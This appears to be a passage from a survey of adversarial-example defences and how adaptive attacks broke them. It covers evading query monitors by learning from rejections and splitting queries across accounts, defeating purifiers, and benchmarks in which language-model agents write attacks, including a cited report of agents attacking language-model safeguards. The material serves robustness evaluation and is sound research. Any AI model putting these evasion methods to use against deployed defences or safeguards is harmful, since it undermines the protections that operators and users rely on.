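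Feng and colleagues built this information into six existing attacks. The attacker first learns from rejections roughly how far apart two queries have to be, then runs the ordinary attack with steps and noise at least that large. If the service still rejects a query, the attacker replaces it with another random one. The method doesn't require the attacker to know which defence is running. They tested 100 images per setting, with a limit of 100,000 queries and a budget of 0.05 for photographs. These are some of the success rates, with the average number of queries for the new attacks that succeeded:

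| Defence and data | Attack | Unmodified | With query blinding | Using rejections | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Boundary-following | 0% | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | NES | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | Boundary-following | 0% | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 29% | 35% | 99% | 191 |
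| PIHA, ImageNet | SurFree | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | HopSkipJump | 0% | 1% | 100% | 985 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | SurFree | 91% | 0% | 98% | 455 |

HopSkipJump estimates gradients at the decision boundary using only labels, while SurFree searches for better directions without estimating a gradient. Feng and colleagues report that attack success rose from almost 0% to almost 100%, which is accurate for the best attack on Blacklight. However, unmodified SurFree already evaded IIoT-SDA 91% of the time.

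Feng and colleagues evaded the 2019 monitor at least 98% of the time by spreading the queries of existing, unmodified attacks across 2 to 21 accounts. The original tests required hundreds of accounts, mainly because the attacks in them needed more queries. The boundary-following attack that Feng and colleagues used counted any wrong class as a success and took 680 queries, while the one in the 2019 tests aimed at a particular class and took about 14,700.

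Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against attackers who added noise, rotated images or took larger steps, and reported that it detected every attack that succeeded. However, they counted an attack as detected if Blacklight flagged even one of its queries. An attack that provokes rejections on purpose would therefore count as detected even though it would still produce an adversarial example. The important measure is how often attacks succeed after the defence has responded.

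Changing Blacklight's settings helped little. A looser threshold, which also flags images that are less similar, raised false positives from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small photographs, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time when Blacklight and PIHA ran together. The extra cost to the attacker was also small. NES needs about 900 queries to attack an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 1,540 with Blacklight, which adds less than a dollar at the prices commercial services charged. The largest increase was about $18.

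### The trade-off with false positives

If attackers space out their queries, the defender can loosen the threshold, but will then flag more harmless images. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved limits on what a defender can achieve. In their simplest model, the defence rounds every pixel value to a whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier one. Then

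detection rate ≤ 1 − E · (1 − F)

where F is the false-positive rate and E is the probability that the attacker's noise changes at least one rounded value, starting from an image at the centre of its bins. If E is 0.9 and F is 0.1%, the defence can detect at most about 10% of the noisy queries. Accepting 10% false positives raises the limit only to 19%. The size of the noise, which determines E, matters much more.

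The published formula for E gives the probability that every rounded value changes, although one change is enough. The resulting limit still holds, but for an image with thousands of values it is so close to 100% that it rules out almost nothing. A second theorem covers similarity measures that change smoothly with the image. In that theorem, the false-positive rate F appears only in the factor 1/(1 − F), which is 1.001 when F is 0.1% and 1.010 when F is 1%. The proofs therefore give little information about the settings a real service would choose.

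Hooda and colleagues tested the hashes of Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images from each of two collections. Higher detection rates always came with more false positives, and larger noise in the attacker's queries made this trade-off worse for the defender. Larger noise also made the attack less effective, because the gradients estimated with it raised the classifier's loss less. This explains why stateful defences can slow an attack even when they can't detect it. Feng and colleagues' results show that the slowdown was usually too small to matter.

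### Judging the whole sequence

An attacker can keep each pair of queries just outside the threshold, but a thousand queries about one image still resemble each other more than a thousand unrelated queries do. Li, Zhang and colleagues use this resemblance in a defence called query provenance analysis. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a low threshold, and adds up the similarities within each connected group.

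Suppose Blacklight rejects queries that share more than half of their hashes, and an attacker keeps the overlap at 30%. Blacklight then rejects none of the queries. But a group of 40 connected by 39 links has a total score of 39 × 0.3 = 11.7, while two harmless images that happen to resemble each other score 0.3. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network then analyses each group's shape, because an attack tends to spread out around one image, move on and spread out again.

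Against the attacks that use rejections, this defence lowered the average success rate to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight and 87.72% for PIHA. But on CIFAR-10, Square Attack still succeeded 20% of the time, and QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump, succeeded 18% of the time. Some of their searches finished within ten queries, too few for the neural network, which examines only groups of more than 15.

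These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacks adapt to a similarity threshold but were not designed to disguise a group. The neural network had also trained on examples of the same attack algorithms. An attacker who knew about the graph would try to keep the groups small or break the links between them. In tests with four attacks running at once among harmless queries that made up 99% of the traffic, the defence still found 94% to 97% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of the harmless ones.

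### Harmless near-duplicates

Harmless queries can also be similar, as when a security camera sends thousands of almost identical frames or a doctor uploads several images of the same tissue. The usual tests leave out such cases because they draw harmless queries from collections of unrelated photographs. Li, Zhang and colleagues also submitted the frames of 100 videos of people's faces. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames, compared with around 0.1% of unrelated photographs. PIHA flagged 23.66% of the frames, and query provenance analysis flagged 0.23%.

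Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use class probabilities, or soft labels, to address near-duplicates. Their method groups similar queries using a loose threshold and random choices that the attacker can't predict. It then tracks the probability of the class predicted for the first image across the group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. They expect it to vary without a pattern for frames from a fixed camera.

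The Ljung–Box test measures this by checking whether values in a series are correlated with the ones before them. For the correlation r between neighbouring values in a series of n queries, it computes

Q = n(n + 2) · r² / (n − 1)

and the full test adds similar terms for values further apart. With 15 queries and r = 0.7, Q is 8.9, which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. With r = 0.2, Q is 0.73, which would happen about 39% of the time. The method flags a group if this probability is below 2.5%.

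Lee and colleagues hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of which were stills from two video collections. Averaged over five attacks, the results were:

| Images | Defence | Attack queries detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft-label method | 100% | 0% |
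| ImageNet | Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Soft-label method | 100% | 6% |

The paper's abstract gives 6% as the maximum false-positive rate, but this is an average, and the rate for one attack was 9%. The definition is also unclear, because the paper describes both rates as shares of the flagged queries, which would make them add up to 100%. Blacklight's 31% on CIFAR-10 is close to the stills' 29% share of the harmless images, which suggests that the figure is an ordinary false-positive rate. If so, 6% means 420 false alarms among 7,000 images, too many for a busy service.

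In a separate test with complete sequences, including successive camera stills, the soft-label method raised no false alarms. It might do worse with a camera that pans slowly or records a sunset, since the probabilities could then drift without any attack. An attacker might also try to hide the drift by reordering queries, though the options for this are limited if each query depends on the answer to the previous one.

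Lee and colleagues found another weakness in Blacklight. It compares hashes because this is faster than comparing the images themselves, but the two comparisons can give different results. They evaded Blacklight, without first sending many test queries, by producing queries that were nearly identical over most of the image but whose hashes hardly matched. Their own method rounds pixel values partly at random to make such mismatches harder to produce.

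### Stored queries and privacy

Stateful defences work better with a longer history, but storing users' images for longer increases the harm if someone steals or misuses them. Prediction similarity stores each image with a record of who sent it, which is a serious drawback for medical images. Chen and colleagues give privacy and storage as reasons to keep only the encoder's output. At the highest rate Google's image service then allowed, one user could send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours, and the encoded versions would take up 5.5 gigabytes.

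Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes to hold a million fingerprints and can change its secret salt at every reset. The hashes are hard to turn back into images, but someone who obtained both the stored fingerprints and the salt could still check whether a particular image had been submitted to the service.

### Attacks that leave no history

A transfer attack needs only one query to the target, so no comparison with earlier queries can reveal it. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed combining their monitor with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made with several other networks. They tested the resulting classifier on examples made with a network not used in the training, at a budget of 0.05. FGSM examples fooled an ordinary classifier 73.8% of the time and the new one 14.4%. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, clipped to the budget, the rate fell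 from 59.1% to 16.4%.

These rates are close to the new classifier's 14.6% error on unaltered images, so the transferred changes added few errors. But the ordinary classifier's error on unaltered images was only 7.8%, and neither attack was a strong test of transfer. The combination also did not stop query attacks, as the boundary-following attack still succeeded 95% of the time, using about 391 accounts.

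This kind of monitor also protects only against attempts to alter a particular image. The classifier in the main 2019 experiments misclassified about 8% of ordinary test images. So, as Chen and colleagues point out, someone who wanted any error at all could expect to find one after submitting about 13 unrelated images, which would give the monitor no near-copies to detect.

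## Adaptive attacks and the record of broken defences

Feng and colleagues got past the query monitors by using each rejection as information, which would not have helped against a defence that never rejects anything. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack like this one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The same researchers selected thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and found much stronger attacks on every one.

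They chose the thirteen defences to cover different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they fixed the list before they knew the results and reported every case. They also sent their findings to the inventors of each defence. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### Building the attack

The attacker starts by reading the paper and the code and guessing which part of the defence stops ordinary attacks. The attacker then writes a loss that gets around that part, chooses an algorithm to maximise it, runs the attack, and uses the failures to improve the guess. Running the code can reveal things that the paper doesn't mention. One of the thirteen defences combined three networks, four scores, random sampling and a detector. While attacking it, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker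 could resubmit the same image until the defence misclassified it.

Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise keeping the attack simple, because every extra term in the loss competes for the same perturbation budget and makes failures harder to diagnose. For example, EMPIR classifies by a vote among three networks with different numerical precision. They averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, compared with the 13.5% originally reported for EMPIR at a budget three times as large.

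They also want the loss to be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always brings the attack closer to success. The loss used in the original test of a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training was not consistent. This defence has one detector per class. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is too low. Its inventors attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes.

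Suppose the model gives the correct class, cat, a score of 4 and dog a score of 1. If an attack raises these to 8 and 5, the inventors' loss rises from 1 to 5, but the model still answers "cat". A better loss is the dog score minus the highest other score, which stays at −3 here and becomes positive only when the model answers "dog". Tramèr and colleagues used this loss on each wrong class in turn and lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is worse than plain adversarial training. They had expected the defence to hold because its inventors seemed to have done everything right.

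An attack with a good loss function can still fail if it stops too early. Researchers testing a defence that trains a group of diverse networks began with the inventors' code. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running the attack for 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repeats lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an algorithm that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary back towards it, which reduced accuracy to 0% after a few repeats.

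The order of operations in an attack also matters. Mixup inference is a defence that blends each input with other images and averages the predictions. Its original evaluation averaged the finished perturbations from several weak attacks, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

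These themes are only guides. For example, the loss used to break EMPIR was itself inconsistent, because two of the defence's three networks can outvote the third whatever the average is.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to mask its gradients, which most defences do by accident. Each layer of the network keeps its k strongest signals and sets the others to zero. In the version that seemed most robust, each layer kept one signal in ten.

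A layer that keeps only its strongest signal turns 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50 into 2.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the first two signals into 1.99 and 2.00, the output becomes 0, 2.00 and 0, and the next layer receives a completely different input. With many such layers, the loss looks like a staircase with irregular steps. Tramèr and colleagues found several jumps along a line that changed the input by only 0.1%. The gradient gives the slope of the current step but no information about the next jump.

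Xiao and colleagues tested the network with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, assuming that an attack that uses gradients is always stronger than one that doesn't. Even good transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy of 50%.

An attacker can get around this by estimating the average slope of the loss across many small jumps. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues tried 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the perturbation budget and averaged their effects. The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, and that of a network without adversarial training from 13.1% to 0%.

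When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, it lowered the defence's robust accuracy from a claimed 52.4% to 18.50%, but FAB, one of its component attacks, did not fool the network on any image. The staircase also explains this failure, because FAB uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, and that estimate is useless on a staircase.

The 0.16% accuracy is also far below the more than 40% that plain adversarial training gives a network of the same type. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had weakened the inner attack, so the network trained on images that were hardly adversarial.

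### ME-Net

ME-Net suffered the same damage, although its inventors, Yang and colleagues, had tested it much more thoroughly. It deletes a random share of an image's pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which infers the missing entries of a table from regularities in the rest. A classifier trained on such reconstructions then labels the result. In the stronger version, Yang and colleagues also attacked the images during training, using PGD with BPDA to get past the reconstruction.

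They used the same combination for testing and restarted it from several random points. But every gradient came from a single random deletion, while the next prediction used another. Restarts don't fix this, because each new run follows equally noisy gradients. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 deletions at each step, as in EOT:

| ME-Net version | PGD with BPDA | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 35% | 15% |
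| With adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

In Croce and Hein's test, the adversarially trained version fell from a claimed 52.8% to 26.3%. Both results are below what the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone, probably because the inner attack also lacked the averaging.

While looking for bugs in their attack, Tramèr and colleagues tested it on the classifier without the deletion and reconstruction steps. They could not get the classifier's accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network's would have dropped to about zero. Training on damaged images had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, and the random deletions made it look much more robust than it was.

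### Four versions of Sabre

The errors in these two cases took some expertise to find. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes a much simpler one in Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The Sabre paper, accepted by a leading security conference in 2024, reported that the best attacks succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 29% for the previous best defence.

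The filter had a usable gradient, but the test code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced the true gradient with a much worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell below 5% with a 7-step attack and to 0% with 100 steps.

The Sabre paper contained warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. It also reported that Sabre's accuracy on spoken commands rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a published checklist and screenshots of the paper. The paper also reported about 30% accuracy on digits for adversarial training, which actually reaches about 90%, and this made Sabre's advantage look far larger than it could have been.

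Carlini's account of what followed is detailed but one-sided. Diallo and Patras agreed that the change reduced accuracy to zero. They then released a version that rounded pixel values, and said that rounding had always been part of the defence but was too minor to describe. Their rounding function used a hand-made gradient that pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere. This made BPDA the right tool now, and adding it raised the attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 model to 100%.

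On digits the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, because this version of Sabre rounded every pixel to black or white. A change of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the midpoint, so rounding alone protects such images. Earlier work had reported a 13% attack success rate against rounding without Sabre.

A third version rounded the values in another place. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack, and accuracy was again 0%. The fourth version, which its inventors said was the code behind the original experiments, removed all rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of every PGD step, which lowered accuracy to 4%.

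Each revision of Sabre blocked the previous attack, but a small change to the attack defeated the new version. Diallo and Patras had also told Carlini that Sabre was meant to resist the attacks in the paper, not future ones. Almost any defence can meet that standard, and meeting it gives a user no protection once somebody changes a line of code.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, was more convincing. It feeds noisy copies of the image at several resolutions into one network together and takes a separate set of class scores from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is 0. Each class's final score is its third-highest across the layers, so one layer with an extreme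 score can't determine the result.

The defence had withstood AutoAttack, and its gradients were visually meaningful. When an attacker used them to alter a blank image towards the class "cat", cat-like features appeared. Adversarially trained networks also have this property, so it seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the released code and strengthened the attack one step at a time. These are the accuracies on 100 test images at 8/255:

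| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also use more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax did the most to make the original test unreliable. At any moment, each class's output depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the image can switch which ones, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attack. The copy without CrossMax has a smoother loss, and many of the images that fool it also fool the real defence. None of the steps in the table needed a new technique. The paper that introduced the defence reports a higher figure of 72% for CIFAR-10, but this comes from larger models that were unreleased at the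 time of the retest, so the retest does not cover it directly.

The first version of this retest was wrong. It ran several attacks in a row, and each measured its perturbation limit from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues thanked him in the corrected report. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program that runs independently of the attack.

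The visual argument failed too. Robust networks often have gradients that make visual sense, but ME-Net's bare classifier also had them and was only slightly robust.

### Purifying images with a diffusion model

DiffPure adds noise to the input, uses a diffusion model to remove it over many small steps, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes so that the model removes both. The robust accuracy originally reported for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this figure came from AutoAttack with estimated gradients.

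An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, list three obstacles: the gradient can vanish or explode, the computer has to store the intermediate results of a very long calculation, and every run uses fresh random noise. Some earlier tests had avoided the memory problem by leaving the diffusion steps out of the gradient.

BPDA with the identity as a substitute does not work against diffusion purifiers either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how various purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave them nearly unchanged, so the identity is a good approximation. Diffusion purifiers redraw parts of even clean images, so an attack based on the identity moves in the wrong direction.

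Attackers can solve the memory problem by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others when calculating the gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that PGD with exact gradients computed this way lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 55.96%, and that of GDMP, a similar defence, from 90.10% to 40.97%. *ADBM* (2024) recommends using exact gradients with many attack steps and averaging over many noise draws, and argues that the heavy computation is worthwhile.

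DiffPure's corrected robust accuracy of 56% was still respectable next to that of the adversarially trained networks of 2020. The figure is an upper bound, and probably few people have tried hard to lower it, because the attack takes so much computation.

DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, reduced the accuracy of two diffusion purifiers to 0.0%, according to *TARO* (2026). It makes smooth changes across the image, which a denoiser tends not to remove, and limits them by how similar the image looks rather than by a cap on each pixel value. It therefore does not test the claims about 8/255, but it refutes the broader hope that purification removes whatever an attacker adds. *TARO* proposes a purifier that kept substantial accuracy under the same attack, though this result, like DiffPure's earlier 70.64%, was reported by the defence's own inventors.

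Much simpler purifiers have reappeared as defences for AI agents that shop on web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression on 60 such pages. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to get through it. Adding noise did little better, as accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The figures are rough because there were so few pages, but the drops are too large to be chance. The attack used only techniques from 2018.

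### Can a program build the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". But they also found that breaking all thirteen defences took only known tools, which weakens that conclusion because a program can search for the right combination of existing tools.

In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues presented a program that searches for adaptive attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing their gradients with BPDA. It then tries 64 combinations of attack algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those on more and more images until one is left. It repeats this search on the images on which the chosen attack failed, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

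They ran it on 24 defences and compared it with AutoAttack, which they had extended with BPDA where necessary. On ten defences the program's attacks fooled the model on 3 to 51 percentage points more of the images. On the other 14 they were about as strong and usually faster. Some of the results, with the best hand-made attack where there was one:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automatic search | Hand-made attack |
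|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Feature scattering | 36.74% | 37.11% | – |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 59.53% | 59.51% | – |

The search produced results close to those of experts, using different attacks. For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues had removed NES, the kind of attack known to work, and the program found another that worked. With a sequence of eight attacks instead of three, it lowered the first detector's accuracy to 26.87%, further than the hand-made attack had. Against Hu's detector, it picked a relatively weak form of PGD, whose adversarial examples escaped detection because they did not make the classifier overconfident.

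However, the result depends heavily on computing time. Against k-Winners-Take-All, with a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, a quick search reduced accuracy to 63.56%, while a search that allowed 30 seconds per image for each attack reduced it to 17.70%. The program can also combine only what people have put into it, and Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep inventing new kinds of attack.

Language models might remove that limit, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and clear. The language model receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and a defence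 counts as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

A combination of several agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. The best single model mentioned in the final results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. In a preliminary version, Carlini and colleagues recorded how far an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with each of the 51 real defences. It got 31 to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

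Most of these failures were programming problems that a more capable programmer would overcome. The exception was when a gradient existed but did not help the attack. The agents never found the cause in these cases, and finding it is the central task in an adaptive attack. These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so 37% is best read as a lower bound on what agents can now do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have designed record-setting attack algorithms against language models' safeguards, and proposes agent-built attacks as the minimum test of any defence.

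Programs already do much of the trial and error in adaptive attacks, so the claim that these attacks cannot be automated was too strong. But a defence that withstands an automatic attack, like one that withstands any other attack, may still be weak.

### Why the same thing keeps happening

One explanation is that inventors test their own defences and would prefer the attacks to fail, while an outsider succeeds by lowering the accuracy. This affects which mistakes people notice. Sabre's inventors and reviewers both missed a needless wrapper in its test code that made the defence look better. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had a bug that made the defence look worse, and the defence's inventor found it.

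Publication incentives add to the problem, because a high robustness figure helps a paper get accepted. Carlini and colleagues write that researchers usually don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, which is why attack papers cover eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Perhaps nobody has tried to break many of the others. This account is plausible, but it rests on the experience of people who write attack papers, not on measurements of incentives.

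Neither explanation is enough by itself, because both apply to adversarial training. Its inventors also test their own networks and want to publish, yet AutoAttack lowered their main claims by only three to five points, and the automatic search lowered them by less than a tenth of a point more. Plain adversarial training adds no component that could make an attack fail by accident. Most of the broken defences added such a component, and self-interest made it easy to overlook that attacks were failing for this reason.

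These errors are much more common in the published record because robust defences are hard to design. Suppose, for illustration, that one new design in 50 is as robust as it seems, and that a weak test passes every good design and 20% of the bad ones. Of 50 designs, one good one and about ten bad ones pass, so only about 9% of the designs that pass are robust. If a better test passes just 2% of the bad designs, about half of those that pass are robust. Honest researchers can therefore produce a literature that is mostly wrong, even with a test that rejects 80% of bad designs.

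Zhang and colleagues think the main problem is how defences are tested, since known techniques were enough to break the latest defence too. Poor testing explains why false claims of robustness are published, but not why true ones are so rare, and better testing alone will not produce a robust classifier. They advise inventors to try every known attack strategy before claiming robustness, and say that a new defence built from ideas that failed before needs especially strong evidence. They don't want researchers to drop such ideas, and adversarial training itself revived an approach that others had wrongly dismissed.

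### Model inversion

If these explanations are right, the pattern should appear wherever a failed attack counts as evidence of safety. It does appear in model inversion, where the attacker tries to reconstruct training data from a trained model. In the usual test, the attacker targets a face-recognition model using a generator that produces realistic faces. The attacker adjusts the generator's input until the model identifies the generated face as a particular person with high confidence. A separate classifier is then used to check whether the image shows that person.

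Researchers have proposed many defences and have mostly tested them with one standard attack at its published settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the generator and the models, and changed only the attack's loss and its step size, which they made ten times larger. The table gives the share of reconstructions that the judging classifier recognised on one collection of faces:

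| Model | Standard attack | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Training with NegLS suppresses the gradients the attack relies on. One of the new losses counters this by setting the target for the person's probability at about 1.05 instead of 1. Because no probability can reach 1.05, the gradient for that person's logit is still about −0.05 when the model is completely certain, and the attack can keep improving the picture. With an ordinary target of 1, the gradient would be zero, as in the saturated classifiers that PGD could not attack.

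The undefended model also leaked more under the new attacks, so part of each increase comes from a stronger attack rather than from overcoming a defence. Models trained with NegLS and TL-DMI still leaked less than the undefended model, which may mean that these defences offer real protection or that the attacks could be improved further.

The judging classifier was a second source of error. When Smith and colleagues judged the same pictures with an adversarially trained classifier instead of the standard one, the share of recognised faces rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one target model, which was itself adversarially trained.

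## Tests and guarantees for a robustness claim

The Sabre paper reported 93% accuracy at a budget large enough to turn every image grey, which a reader could have recognised as impossible without running any code. Carlini and colleagues collected checks of this kind in their 2019 guidelines, including each one because it would have exposed the flaw in several broken defences. Most of the checks compare the results of several attacks on one model.

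### Checks on the attack

These are the main checks on a white-box attack such as PGD:

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget step by step | Accuracy keeps falling, eventually to zero | The attack is broken |
| Compare many steps with one step | Many steps do at least as well | The gradient leads the attack astray |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
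| Try attacks without gradients, and transfer attacks | The white-box attack does at least as well | The model masks its gradients |
| Change the loss | Accuracy stays roughly the same | At least one loss gives poor directions |
| Add random noise, with 10,000 or more draws per image | Noise does worse than the attack | The attack is hardly searching at all |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | The attack succeeds | The attack code has a bug |

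The first check, recommended by Carlini and colleagues, is to plot accuracy against the attacker's budget until accuracy reaches zero. It requires no knowledge of the defence. A large enough budget lets the attacker turn every image solid grey, and on ten equally common classes a model can then be right at most 10% of the time. With a still larger budget, the attacker can replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, and any model that recognises dogs then gives the wrong answer. The plot also shows whether accuracy ever rises with the budget, as it did for one of the ballot classifiers.

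Checking the number of steps shows only that the attack has stopped improving, and it can still be weak at that point. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually levels off after a few steps, often at a lower loss than their own version of PGD reaches.

White-box and gradient-free attacks should be compared image by image, because average success rates can hide gradient masking. Suppose PGD fools a model on 50 of 100 images and Square Attack fools it on 45, including 20 that PGD missed. PGD has the higher success rate, as expected of a white-box attack, but the gradient did not lead it to adversarial examples for those 20 images. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images on a model without masking. They also point out that randomised defences tend to defeat gradient-free attacks, so a failed gradient-free attack means little against those defences.

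A large gap between the accuracies measured with different attack losses, like the one a reviewer noticed in the feature scattering results, is a warning sign, but the published claim may still be nearly right. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues whose logits were so large that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient became zero. Their attack left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. The published claim was 43.17%, only about three points above the 40.22% that the network kept under all four attacks in AutoAttack.

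When one component makes a defence hard to attack, the tester can isolate its effect. A randomised defence with its random choices fixed should be easy to attack, and so should an ordinary network with the defence's rounding step placed in front of it. If either attack fails, the tester knows which part to work on.

All of this is much easier with the original code and weights. The researchers who tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a one-line script that classifies an image with the full defence.

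### Why passing is not enough

Croce and Hein found that papers could overestimate robustness even when their authors tried to follow the guidelines. They blame the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defence, and they designed AutoAttack to provide one. A more basic reason is that the checks only detect attacks that fail visibly. Feature scattering, for example, passes several of the checks.

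A good defence can also fail a check. Mądry's network for handwritten digits kept 88.56% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 90.57% under the best gradient attack. When an attack without gradients does better, it is a standard sign of gradient masking. Yet all four attacks together lowered the claimed robust accuracy by only 1.12 points. Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack on all nine digit networks in that study, so the sign is common on this dataset and doesn't measure the error in the claimed accuracy.

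Carlini and colleagues anticipated both problems. They called their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and noted that Mądry's defence does not satisfy every item. They expected researchers to make different mistakes in future and advised against following the list without considering the particular defence.

### How to combine repeated runs

A tester who runs one attack several times has to combine the results image by image, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. Suppose that, out of four images, one run fools the model only on the first and another only on the second. Accuracy is 75% in each run, so taking the worse run gives 75%, while counting both successes gives 50%.

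Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly under run a, and 0 if it does not. The two calculations are

right: average over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ]

wrong: min over a of [ average over x of c(a, x) ]

A reviewer of *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* spotted this error. Zhang and Wang had described running five separate evaluations and reporting the worst. The reviewer wrote that they had either explained or applied the method wrongly.

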